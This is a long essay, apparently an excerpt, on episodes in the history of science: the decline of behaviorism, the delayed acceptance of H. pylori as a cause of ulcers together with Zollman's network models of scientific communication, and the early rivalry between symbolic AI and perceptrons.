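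Textbooks later oversimplified the dispute. Robert Jensen's *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that many wrongly presented the latent learning experiments as unequivocal proof that animals can learn without reinforcement. Lumen Learning even describes the third group as running quickly through the maze on day 11, before they could have known there was food at the end.

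Each theory could be adjusted to make the main results about as probable as its rivals did, so the likelihood ratio stayed near 1. Geologists faced the same problem when they let the rate of sea-floor spreading vary from one magnetic stripe to the next, but they solved it by finding many stripes that fitted a single rate. Psychologists had no comparable way to fix the strength of a habit or the detail of a cognitive map in advance.

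### The Brelands' misbehaving animals

Keller and Marian Breland had trained under Skinner and ran a business that conditioned animals for shows, advertisements and museum exhibits. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they reported conditioning more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. The methods usually worked, but some animals that had learned a task later stopped doing it properly.

The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. When they required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together for minutes and dipped them in and out of the box without letting go. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not earn enough food for the day. Chickens had to peck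 a capsule off a slide, but about a fifth of them dragged it into the cage and hammered it on the floor.

In each case, the animal delayed or lost its reward by doing something that nobody had reinforced. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse, so too little hunger couldn't have been the cause. The Brelands noticed that raccoons, pigs and chickens do these things in the wild when they look for food or prepare it. They called the shift toward these behaviors instinctive drift, and concluded that behaviorists had been wrong to assume that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that any response can be conditioned to any stimulus about equally well.

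These were anecdotes from a business, without control groups, but the failures were large and happened in one pig after another. Learning theorists later offered a partial explanation. The coin had become a signal for food, as the bell had for Pavlov's dogs, so the animal treated it like food. This explains why the behaviour appeared, but predicting that pigs will root rather than rub still requires knowledge of pigs. Marian Breland later recalled, in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper, while behavior analysts who criticized it thought the couple were abandoning their field. Skinner thought so too at first, though they later made up.

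### Garcia and Koelling's rats

Psychologists of the time explicitly assumed that any response can be attached to any stimulus. Macmillan quotes Gregory Kimble, who wrote in 1956 that just about anything an organism can do can be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive. John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested a version of this in 1966. Their rats drank sweet water from a spout that produced a flash and a click whenever they licked it. Garcia and Koelling gave some rats an electric shock and made others ill, for example with X-rays. They then tested the two cues separately by offering sweet water without the flash and click, and plain water with them.

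Rats that had been shocked avoided the bright, noisy water but still drank the sweet water, and rats that had been ill did the opposite. This is hard to explain unless rats connect some events more readily than others, and Kimble's principle gave no reason to expect it. If the only difference were that the taste was easier to notice, both groups should have avoided the sweet water more than the bright, noisy water, and if it were that illness was the stronger punishment, the ill rats should have avoided both kinds of water more than the shocked rats did.

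Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers said he and Koelling had used too many treatments, others said too few, and one objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shocked rats avoided pellets of a particular size, and ill rats avoided a particular taste. The reviewers had some reason for caution. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* calls the 1966 experiment a landmark but says it lacked important controls, which later work supplied. For instance, illness might make rats wary of all tastes, even if they had not connected any taste with being ill.

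Both anomalies were good evidence against the idea that the same laws of conditioning apply everywhere. But they didn't support cognitive psychology, since an inherited tendency to associate illness with food doesn't require a rat to reason or form a mental map. Learning theorists could accommodate both anomalies by adding biological limits to their theories, as many did.

### Chomsky's review of Skinner

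In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with the concepts he had developed for rats and pigeons. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the book in a review two years later, arguing that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings when a rat presses a lever but lose them when Skinner applies them to conversation. For Skinner, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some property of the painting. But if the same person had said that it was crooked or clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have named a different property. Chomsky's objection was that Skinner couldn't predict what the person would say, because he identified the stimulus only after hearing the response.

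Chomsky made a similar objection to reinforcement. Skinner allowed that people can reinforce themselves, and that a writer may be reinforced by readers who are not yet born. Chomsky thought that if the term is used this broadly, saying that reinforcement explains what people say adds little to saying that they wanted to say it. He also pointed out that children quickly come to produce and understand sentences they have never heard, and suggested that they must have an inborn ability to work out a grammar.

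Kenneth MacCorquodale published the best-known behaviorist reply in 1970. He described Skinner's book as a hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also apply to speech, and said Chomsky had not disproved it. He pointed out that several of Chomsky's criticisms applied to Hull's idea that reinforcement reduces a drive, which Skinner did not hold. He also argued that people normally have to work out causes afterwards outside a laboratory, and that what a speaker says about a painting depends on circumstances besides the painting, such as who is listening and what they have just asked.

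Roediger, himself a cognitive psychologist, thinks that MacCorquodale refuted Chomsky's review rather effectively and that the review was only a minor cause of the change in psychology. The first judgement seems too generous to Skinner. MacCorquodale showed that Skinner's hypothesis was still possible, but a hypothesis that fits whatever a speaker says has little evidence in its favour. Chomsky did no experiments on how children learn to speak, so his review was stronger as criticism than as support for his own view.

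### What computers offered

Behaviorists could fairly object that theories of mental processes would lead back to the endless arguments of the introspectionists. Computers and information theory suggested a way to avoid this. Claude Shannon's information theory measures a choice among N equally likely alternatives as log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight tones requires 3 bits. In a 1956 paper, George Miller compared experiments on how well people identify tones, tastes and other stimuli. For tones, performance levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly six tones (2^2.5). Miller could thus describe a limit on the mind the way engineers describe a limit on a telephone line.

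Computer programs gave psychologists a way to state what happens between stimulus and response. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented an early AI program as a theory of how people solve problems. A program has to specify every step, so a theory written as a program can't rely on vague mental terms, and researchers can compare its steps with what people do.

Saul Sternberg's 1966 experiment shows how psychologists tested such ideas. He gave people up to six digits to remember, then showed them another digit and asked whether it was in the set. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggests that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones in turn. If they stopped when they found a match, they would on average search only about half the set before answering "yes", so each additional digit should slow "yes" answers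 about half as much as "no" answers. Sternberg found that it slowed both equally, and concluded that people search the whole set even after finding the digit. Others later showed that some models in which people compare all the digits at once predict the same times, so this experiment did not rule out every rival either. But it did count against the idea that people check the digits in turn and stop at a match, even though nobody could observe the search.

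Sternberg measured how long people took to press a button, which any behaviorist would have accepted as evidence. Cognitive psychologists kept most of Watson's rule about observations but dropped the restriction on what their theories could mention. They borrowed less from other fields' literature than their reputation suggests. *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8 to 10 per cent of the journal citations in cognitive work of the late 1980s were to journals outside psychology, compared with 15 to 19 per cent in behaviorist work.

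### Counting citations

Engelen and colleagues used 332,498 articles from English-language psychology journals to trace both approaches from 1946 to 1990. For pairs of authors, they compared the number of articles that cited both with the number expected by chance, since psychologists who do similar work tend to be cited together. Suppose 500 of 10,000 articles cite Hull and 200 cite Skinner. If these citations were independent, about 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10 articles would cite both. If 40 do, the two are cited together four times as often as expected.

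A program then grouped strongly connected authors into clusters, separately for each five-year period. The researchers identified the behaviorist and cognitive clusters by the well-known psychologists in them. They repeated this for networks of roughly the 200, 800, 3,200 and 12,800 most-cited authors, leaving out networks with too few citations to interpret. The table gives the range of each approach's share of citations across these networks.

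| Period | Behaviorist share (%) | Cognitive share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21 | 0 |
| 1951–55 | 18–31 | 0 |
| 1956–60 | 15–37 | 0 |
| 1961–65 | 20–38 | 13–18 |
| 1966–70 | 20–23 | 13–28 |
| 1971–75 | 19–25 | 16–26 |
| 1976–80 | 11–21 | 21–26 |
| 1981–85 | 7–11 | 21–29 |
| 1986–90 | 5–9 | 23–33 |

The network of the top 200 authors had no separate cognitive cluster in 1961–65 and no separate behaviorist cluster in 1986–90, so the cognitive and behaviorist ranges for those respective years leave it out.

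Engelen and colleagues conclude that behaviorism peaked in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when younger researchers joined and Skinner first entered the 20 most-cited authors. Textbooks usually say that it dominated psychology earlier, just before and after the Second World War. But in 1946–50, behaviorists received 21 per cent of the citations in the smallest network, compared with 35 per cent for authors who worked on intelligence and personality tests and 18 per cent for psychoanalysts. Hull was the only behaviorist among the ten most-cited authors, with about half as many citations as Freud.

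The date of the peak is uncertain because it depends on how many authors are counted. The behaviorist share was highest in 1961–65 among the top 200 authors, in 1951–55 among the top 800 and in 1971–75 among the top 3,200. The highest figure, 38 per cent, also includes Miller and other early cognitive psychologists, whom the program grouped with the behaviorists. In the larger networks for the same years, which separate the two groups, the behaviorist share was 20 to 22 per cent. The data can't show how influential behaviorism was before 1946.

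Among the top 800 authors, the cognitive share rose from 18 per cent in 1961–65 to 26 per cent ten years later, while the behaviorist share stayed at about 21 per cent. The shares of psychoanalysts and mental testers fell. In the late 1960s, the most-cited cognitive psychologists had a median age of about 43, compared with 51 for the most-cited behaviorists. The behaviorist share fell only after 1975, and it fell fastest among the most-cited authors, perhaps because less prominent psychologists went on doing the kind of work they had learned as students.

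### Why other counts disagree

In 1993, however, Friman and three colleagues examined citations to leading cognitive, behavioral and psychoanalytic journals from 1979 to 1988, and found that cognitive psychology was rising but behavioral psychology was not falling. In 1999, Richard Robins and colleagues found a decline in citations to the same behavioral journals, but they counted only citations from four general journals, including *Psychological Review*. Both findings could be correct if behaviorists kept citing one another while other psychologists cited them less.

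This doesn't fully reconcile Friman's result with the later study. In the largest network, behaviorist citations fell in number as well as share, from roughly 117,000 in 1976–80 (16 percent of about 729,000) to 94,000 in 1986–90 (9 percent of about 1,044,000). The choice of journals probably explains much of the remaining difference. Two of the four behavioral journals published research on behavior therapy, whereas Engelen and colleagues found prominent behavior therapists such as Albert Bandura in a separate psychotherapy cluster.

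In *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties* (2007), Spear disputed that cognitive psychology had come to dominate psychology. The four general journals' citations to the leading cognitive journals peaked in 1995, at 344 of 16,727 citations, or about 2 per cent. Cognitive psychology accounted for 3 to 4 per cent of new psychology doctorates, while clinical and counselling psychology accounted for about half. Spear concluded that cognitive psychology was a new specialty in a discipline that had never been unified.

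The 2 per cent figure understates cognitive psychology, because it counts four specialist journals and misses cognitive work published elsewhere. But Spear is right that cognitive psychologists did not take over the whole discipline. Their share in the co-citation study never exceeded a third. Spear also provides some independent support for a late peak in behaviorism. Terms such as "conditioning" became more common in psychology articles from 1950 until about 1970. If behaviorism had dominated since before the war, they should have been common all along.

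### Revolution, gradual change or founding story

Some historians call the shift from behaviorism to cognitive psychology a revolution in Kuhn's sense, with behaviorism as the paradigm that was replaced. George Mandler, a cognitive psychologist who took part, called the shift slow and piecemeal. Others consider the revolution an origin myth that cognitive psychologists told to give their field a shared identity. In *Looking back* (Hobbs and Burman, 2009), Sandy Hobbs defends this last view, arguing that other schools flourished alongside behaviorism and that psychologists never stopped studying attention and other cognitive topics. Jeremy Burman replies that behaviorists did dominate in North America, and quotes George Miller's recollection that behaviorists owned the honours, the textbooks and the money.

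Miller was on the winning side and was recalling events from decades earlier, so his testimony needs corroboration. Citation counts can't corroborate it, because a school could control appointments and grants while receiving a fifth of the citations. They also don't measure how widely psychologists accepted the behaviorist rule about evidence. A researcher who tested intelligence might have followed that rule without citing Hull or Skinner.

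The account of gradual change fits the citation counts best. In a Kuhnian revolution, the cognitive share should have grown mainly by taking citations from behaviorists, but for about a decade it did not. Yet the view that the whole change was a myth doesn't account for the behaviorist share's later fall from about a fifth of citations to less than a tenth. Roediger suggests that nobody really showed behaviorism to be wrong, and that exciting new experiments attracted graduate students who would otherwise have worked with animals. He also says that behaviorists had become absorbed in ever smaller problems. The experiments gave psychologists good reason to think that they could study mental processes rigorously, which many behaviorists had doubted. They were much weaker evidence against behaviorist accounts of how animals learn, on which Sternberg's button-press experiments had little bearing.

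### What survived

Behaviorists kept their own journals, societies and clinical methods. Roediger reported in 2004 that the Association for Behavior Analysis had more than 4,200 members and that therapists used behaviorist techniques to treat phobias and stuttering. Another technique is the token economy, in which patients on a psychiatric ward earn tokens for desired behaviour and exchange them for privileges. Roediger also called behaviorist training the only hope so far for autistic children, which was an overstatement. Many autistic adults have since objected to the aims and methods of this training, known as applied behavior analysis, but it remains in wide use.

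Learning theory survived too, partly by accepting something like Tolman's expectations. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns in proportion to how much an outcome surprises it. In a simple form, their equation is

ΔV = k(λ − V),

where V is how strongly the signals present predict the outcome, λ is the most the outcome can support, and k sets the speed of learning. If k is 0.3, λ is 1 and V starts at 0, the first pairing of a light with food raises V to 0.3 and the second to 0.51. Once the light fully predicts the food, V equals λ, so an animal that then gets a tone together with the light should learn nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin had already found this effect, called blocking, in rats. Roediger described the equation as the main theoretical model in the neurobiology of learning, and Rescorla was among the most-cited authors in the small behaviorist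 cluster of the late 1980s.

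## Peptic ulcers and the missed bacterium, 1954 to 1994

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the part of the intestine just below it. In the 1950s, most doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid, often together with stress. By 1994, an expert panel was recommending antibiotics, because two doctors in Perth, Australia, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, had linked ulcers to a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Other researchers had seen spiral bacteria in human stomachs decades before Warren and Marshall, but a large study in 1954 found none. Philosophers have used the episode to argue that scientists sometimes share results too freely, though the history probably does not support them.

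### Palmer's biopsies

In 1938, J. L. Doenges reported spiral bacteria in 43 per cent of 242 stomachs examined after death, but most of the tissue had decayed too much for him to draw conclusions. Two years later, A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron searched stomach tissue that surgeons had removed from 35 patients and found spiral bacteria in 37 per cent. They thought the bacteria were harmless and had moved into tissue near ulcers and tumours.

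The American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for the bacteria in a much larger group, using biopsies, which are small samples of the stomach lining taken from living people. He reported the results in *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human* (1954). According to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), he examined 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. He concluded that earlier researchers had seen bacteria from the mouth, which multiplied only after death or close to an ulcer.

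Palmer stained his samples with haematoxylin and eosin, the usual stain for tissue. It shows human cells well, but these bacteria are hard to see with it. A silver stain makes them obvious. Freedberg and Barron had warned about this. Palmer cited their paper but did not use silver.

Some accounts say Palmer used a Gram stain, a common stain for bacteria, but that would make his result harder to explain. In *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, Marshall and Warren (1984) compared the silver and Gram stains in 96 patients. They saw spiral bacteria in 56 patients, 55 with the silver stain and 33 with the Gram stain. A stain that shows the bacteria in more than half of the patients who have them would not miss every case among a thousand people. Even haematoxylin and eosin does not hide the bacteria completely, so the stain is the most likely explanation of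 Palmer's result, but perhaps not a complete one.

### Why doctors blamed acid

The saying "no acid, no ulcer" dates from 1910. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong acid could cause ulcers by itself, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. Vagotomy remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist James Black identified a receptor as the main trigger of acid secretion, and by the late 1970s there were drugs that blocked it, such as cimetidine. These drugs healed ulcers safely, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them.

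These successes were weaker evidence against a bacterial cause than they appeared. If an infection damages the stomach lining and acid then eats into the damaged spot, reducing the acid will still help the ulcer heal, so the treatments would work under either explanation. The relapses were an anomaly for the view that excess acid was the whole cause, but doctors attributed them to an underlying tendency to get ulcers, which the drugs did not affect.

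Bacterial theories had also done badly. In the 1910s, Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils travelled through the blood and caused ulcers, and he advised surgeons to remove the source. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and many people with infected teeth were otherwise healthy. The number of soldiers with ulcers rose sharply in the Second World War, which drew attention to stress as a possible cause, and some doctors looked for an "ulcer personality".

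Most researchers who wrote in English seem to have lost interest in bacteria before Palmer's study appeared, although the standard history holds that bacteria remained a serious possibility until then. Radomski and colleagues tested that history by searching the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those did so in any detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". The search did not cover other languages, and the database's indexing may have left out some relevant papers, but it would have to have missed a great many for the standard history to be right.

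### Warren and Marshall's patients

Warren, a pathologist, noticed curved bacteria on a stomach biopsy in 1979 and began to look for more. *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis* (Warren and Marshall, 1983), a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, reported that he had found them in 135 biopsies over three years. The bacteria lay under the stomach's mucus coating, where there is little acid. They were almost always present in active gastritis, inflammation in which certain white blood cells invade the stomach lining.

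Marshall and Warren then studied 100 patients who had come to their hospital for a stomach examination. The researchers who graded the tissue, grew the cultures and wrote up the examinations mostly did not know one another's results. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 patients with active gastritis and only 2 of 31 with no inflammation. Almost all the patients with ulcers had them too. The link with gastritis remained when Marshall and Warren excluded everyone with an ulcer, which suggests that the ulcers themselves were not attracting the bacteria.

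Marshall and Warren nearly failed to grow the bacterium. The first 34 cultures produced nothing, probably because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days. The first success came from a plate left in the incubator for six days over Easter. They eventually grew the bacterium from 11 patients.

Marshall and Warren wrote that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect, but they had another clue. Bismuth, the only ulcer treatment that doctors thought reduced relapses, killed the new bacterium, but cimetidine did not. Other evidence was mixed. *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach* (Rollason, Stone and Rhodes, 1984) reported spiral bacteria in 42 per cent of 310 biopsies in Birmingham, England. It confirmed the association with gastritis but found no significant association with ulcers.

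Marshall also drank a culture of the bacterium and developed gastritis. This was good evidence that the bacterium can inflame a healthy stomach, but he did not get an ulcer, so whether it causes ulcers remained an open question.

### Treatment trials and the 1994 panel

A better test was to kill the bacterium and see whether ulcers came back. In 1988, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues published a double-blind trial of 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers. The patients took either cimetidine or bismuth for eight weeks, and for the first ten days also took either an antibiotic or a placebo. The infection cleared in none of the patients given cimetidine and a placebo, and in 70 per cent of those given bismuth and the antibiotic. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of patients whose infection cleared, compared with 61 per cent of those whose infection persisted. Within a year, 21 per cent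 of the healed ulcers had relapsed in the first group and 84 per cent in the second.

These figures compare patients by whether the infection cleared, not by the treatment they were assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Bismuth might also protect the stomach without killing the bacteria. An Austrian trial published in 1993 avoided both problems. All 104 patients took ranitidine, which reduces acid. Half also took two antibiotics, and the other half took placebos. The antibiotics cleared the infection in 89 per cent of patients, compared with 2 per cent on placebos. Over the following year, ulcers came back in 8 per cent of the antibiotic group and 86 per cent of the placebo group. If excess acid were the whole cause, both groups should have relapsed about equally often, so the likelihood ratio strongly favoured infection.

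In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of specialists, general doctors and members of the public to judge the evidence. The panel's statement, NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended that every infected patient with an ulcer take antimicrobial drugs, along with drugs that reduce acid. It did not recommend treating infected people without ulcers. The panel thought the strongest evidence was that eliminating the infection cut the proportion of patients whose ulcers recurred within a year to below 10 per cent.

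The panel was more cautious about the theory. Most infected people never get an ulcer, so something else must contribute, and it was unclear how a bacterium in the stomach could cause an ulcer in the duodenum. Aspirin and similar painkillers can also cause ulcers, as can a rare disease that makes the stomach produce far too much acid. Doctors had good reason to agree on a treatment before they knew how the infection caused ulcers. The change came ten years after Marshall and Warren's paper, but the trials that justified it had appeared only in the last six of those years.

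### What a thousand negative biopsies can show

Palmer used the same stain on all his biopsies, which limits how much they can show, however many there are. His study still looked convincing because it was so large.

Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that the method cannot see the bacterium at all. Suppose also that, if the bacterium is common, half of all people carry it, and a method that works always finds it in a carrier. If there are no bacteria, every biopsy is certain to be negative. If bacteria are common, n biopsies can all be negative in two ways. The method may be blind, with probability 0.1, or it may work and the researcher may happen to have picked n uninfected people, with probability 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no bacteria" is therefore

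1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ).

One negative biopsy gives a ratio of 1.8, five give 7.8, and ten give 9.9. As n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero but the 0.1 stays, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.1 = 10. Palmer's last thousand or so biopsies added almost nothing to it. Ignoring the possibility that the method might be unable to detect the bacterium would give a ratio of 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 after ten biopsies.

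In general, if the chance of blindness is b, the ratio can't exceed 1/b. The number of people who carry the bacterium affects only how fast the ratio approaches that bound. A reader who began with even odds should have ended at 10 to 1 against bacteria, leaving about a 9 per cent chance that they were there. That would justify most researchers, but not all, in working on something else.

Reducing b or adding a method that would fail for different reasons would raise the bound. Palmer could have tried his stain on tissue known to contain spiral bacteria, which Doenges had found in all 43 monkeys he examined. If the stain had shown them, the chance that it could not show such bacteria might have dropped to 1 per cent, which would raise the bound to 100. The check would have been imperfect, because the bacteria in animals are usually longer and have more turns than those Warren found.

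A second method that also has a 10 per cent chance of being blind raises the bound to 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 if the two fail independently. If the second is blind in half the cases where the first is, the bound is only 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20. Two methods can also both fail for unrelated reasons, as they did here. Earlier researchers had tried to culture bacteria from stomachs, but some cultured only gastric juice, and those who cultured biopsies did not use the low-oxygen conditions this bacterium needs. Their failures would have seemed to confirm Palmer's result.

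Later tests could detect the bacterium without anyone seeing it or growing it from the patient. In *Enzyme-Linked Immunosorbent Assay for Campylobacter pyloridis* (1987), whose title uses an early name for the bacterium, Goodwin, Blincow and colleagues measured antibodies to it in the blood of 160 patients and compared the results with their biopsies. In another test, the patient swallows urea containing labelled carbon. The bacterium breaks down urea, so the labelled carbon appears in an infected person's breath. By 1994, NIH put the accuracy of both kinds of test above 95 per cent. The antibody test uses an extract of the cultured bacterium, so nobody could have made it in 1954, but the silver stain was available then.

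### Zollman's model

The bound describes what one careful reader should conclude. In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to ask what happens when many researchers share results. He thought that each researcher who gave up on bacteria after Palmer's study had behaved reasonably, but that the community would have done better if fewer of them had heard of the study so soon.

In his computer model, agents representing scientists choose between two treatments whose success rates they don't know. The rates differ by only 0.001, for example 0.5 and 0.499. Each agent starts with random opinions about both treatments. In each round, it gives 1,000 patients the treatment it currently thinks is better, and it never tries the other just to learn more.

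Agents then update their estimates by Bayes' rule. Each agent has two numbers for each treatment, α and β, which work like counts of imaginary past successes and failures. Its estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n patients, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s. Suppose an agent starts with α = 1 and β = 3, so its estimate is 25 per cent. After 7 successes in 10 patients, α becomes 8 and β becomes 6, and the estimate rises to 8/14, or 57 per cent. Zollman drew the starting values at random between 0 and 4, so a single round of 1,000 patients easily outweighs them.

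An agent updates on its own results and on those of its neighbours in a network. Zollman compared three shapes:

- In a cycle, the agents form a ring and each sees the results of two others.
- In a wheel, there is also an agent at the centre who exchanges results with everyone.
- In a complete network, everyone sees everything.

After 10,000 rounds he checked whether all the agents had settled on the better treatment. They did so most often in the cycle, less often in the wheel, and least often in the complete network. He also tested every possible network of up to six agents, and networks with more connections did worse on average.

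Agents get results only for treatments that somebody is using, so communication can do harm. With 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the true difference between the treatments. If 1,000 patients get the better treatment and another 1,000 get the worse one, the better treatment will show the lower success rate about 48 per cent of the time. In a complete network, every agent sees an unlucky run at once, and if it makes them all switch, nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In a cycle, only the neighbours see it, so agents elsewhere can keep using the better treatment until its advantage becomes clear.

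Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same benefit. When he gave many agents starting values in the thousands, so that new results changed their estimates slowly, the complete network became the most reliable. But when agents were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, in which members pursue different approaches for a while and then converge.

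### Hard problems and easy ones

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran an earlier version of the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten agents and 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage was below 2 per cent when the better treatment succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The advantage disappeared once the better rate reached 52.5 per cent. It also shrank when there were more agents or more patients per round. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better treatment in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

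So limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data and a small difference to detect. Rosenstock and colleagues never found settings in which the cycle was less accurate in this version of the model, but it was always slower. They also point out that it would be odd to withhold data just when data are scarce. It would be better to have some agents keep exploring the less popular option, or to require more evidence before anyone gives up on a theory, since neither measure hides results.

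The ulcer trials were far outside the range in which Zollman's effect appears. A year after treatment, 92 per cent of patients who had taken antibiotics were free of ulcers, compared with 14 per cent of those who had not. Doctors who compared the two treatments on even a few dozen patients would have noticed the difference, but almost nobody compared them.

### Does the ulcer case fit?

Radomski and colleagues object that the ulcer history is not an example of the problem in Zollman's model. Most researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, so Palmer's result cannot have made them do so. Many also thought that acid, heredity and emotional strain all contributed, so they were not choosing between two options. Finally, many people can criticize a study that everyone reads. If the bacterial theory had still had active supporters in 1954, one of them would probably have noticed the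 problem with Palmer's stain.

They doubt that anyone will easily find a better example. A community would have to have worked on the superior theory and then dropped it, mainly because a misleading result spread widely and not because of dogmatism or bias. Usually such a result starts a controversy, and some researchers stay with the losing side. Continental drift is one of the few well-known cases of scientists prematurely rejecting a good theory, but no single misleading result caused them to reject it.

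Palmer's mistake also differed in kind from the one in Zollman's model. Zollman's agents are misled by chance results, which more data will correct if they keep collecting it. More samples would not have corrected Palmer's mistake, because his stain would have failed to show the bacteria in those too. If researchers in a sparse network had all used that stain, they would have reached the same wrong conclusion more slowly, so different methods would have helped them more than fewer connections.

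The Greek doctor John Lykoudis may be a counterexample. He began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. His evidence was uncontrolled, so other doctors had reason to be sceptical, but here they lacked information that might have led one of them to run a trial.

Still, the model can show how a mistake might spread, even if this one didn't spread that way. Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments with human participants that found some evidence for a similar effect. In one, groups of people searched for high payoffs, and the less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. These results give the general idea some support, but not enough to advise scientists to share less.

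### The case for temporary diversity

The argument for transient diversity is better supported than the argument for limiting communication. Rosenstock and colleagues found that in all the models they examined, a group needs some diversity of belief at first to choose well. *Better than Best*, a later paper, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which agents look for a good solution to a problem with many interacting parts. If every agent copies the best solution it can see, the group may settle on a mediocre one and stop exploring. The paper reports that groups can do better when agents copy a solution that is better than their own but not necessarily the best, because they then try a wider range before they agree.

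Diversity can also do harm. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* compares several ways of maintaining it and warns that they can delay agreement on a successful theory. For ulcers, a delay after the trials of the early 1990s would have left patients relapsing when a two-week course of drugs could have prevented it.

How much diversity a field should keep therefore depends on what its evidence could have detected. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study, because its supporters could answer the main objections, for example by arguing that Palmer had used the wrong stain. This seems right, but not every bacterial theory deserved support. Others had failed to reproduce Rosenow's results on teeth and tonsils, and patients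 were losing healthy tissue because of his theory. The claim that bacteria live in the stomach had failed only a test that might not have been able to detect them, and a few pathologists with a silver stain could easily have tested it again.

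## Symbolic AI's victory over neural networks, 1956 to 1974

In the late 1950s, researchers had two main ideas about how to make a machine intelligent. Symbolic AI researchers programmed computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Neural network researchers trained networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, by showing them examples. By the end of the 1960s, symbolic AI had most of the money and the leading laboratories in the United States, and many people believed that a mathematical proof had shown neural networks to be a dead end. The proof was correct, but it did not cover networks with more than one trainable layer, which were the most important case.

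### A program that proved theorems

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It started with five axioms and usually worked backwards from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which it would follow.

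One of its easier problems was to prove that if p implies not-p, then not-p. An axiom states that "p or p" implies p. Replacing each p with not-p shows that "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. The system defines "a implies b" as "not-a or b", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It could not try every possible sequence of steps, so it used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success. Anyone could read and check its proofs, which made the program a good exemplar.

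### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, thought that the brain does not work like a digital computer. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 perceptron, which Rosenblatt's team built at the laboratory. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and 8 response units. The connections from the sensors to the association units were fixed and largely random, and only those from the association units to the response units could change.

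Each of these connections has a weight, w. If v is 1 for an active association unit and 0 for an inactive one, a response unit fires when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ,

where θ is its threshold. To train the perceptron, someone shows it a pattern and compares each response unit's output, o, with the correct output, t. Each weight then changes by

Δw = η(t − o)v,

where η sets the size of the step. Nothing changes if the answer is right. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the weights from active units go up, and if it fired wrongly, they go down.

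Suppose a response unit with two inputs should fire only when both are on. Its threshold is 1.5, its weights are 1 and 0, and the learning rate η is 0.5. When both inputs are on, the sum is 1, so the unit doesn't fire when it should, and both weights rise by 0.5, to 1.5 and 0.5. Now the unit fires when only the first input is on, which is also wrong, so the first weight falls back to 1. The unit then responds correctly to all four combinations of inputs.

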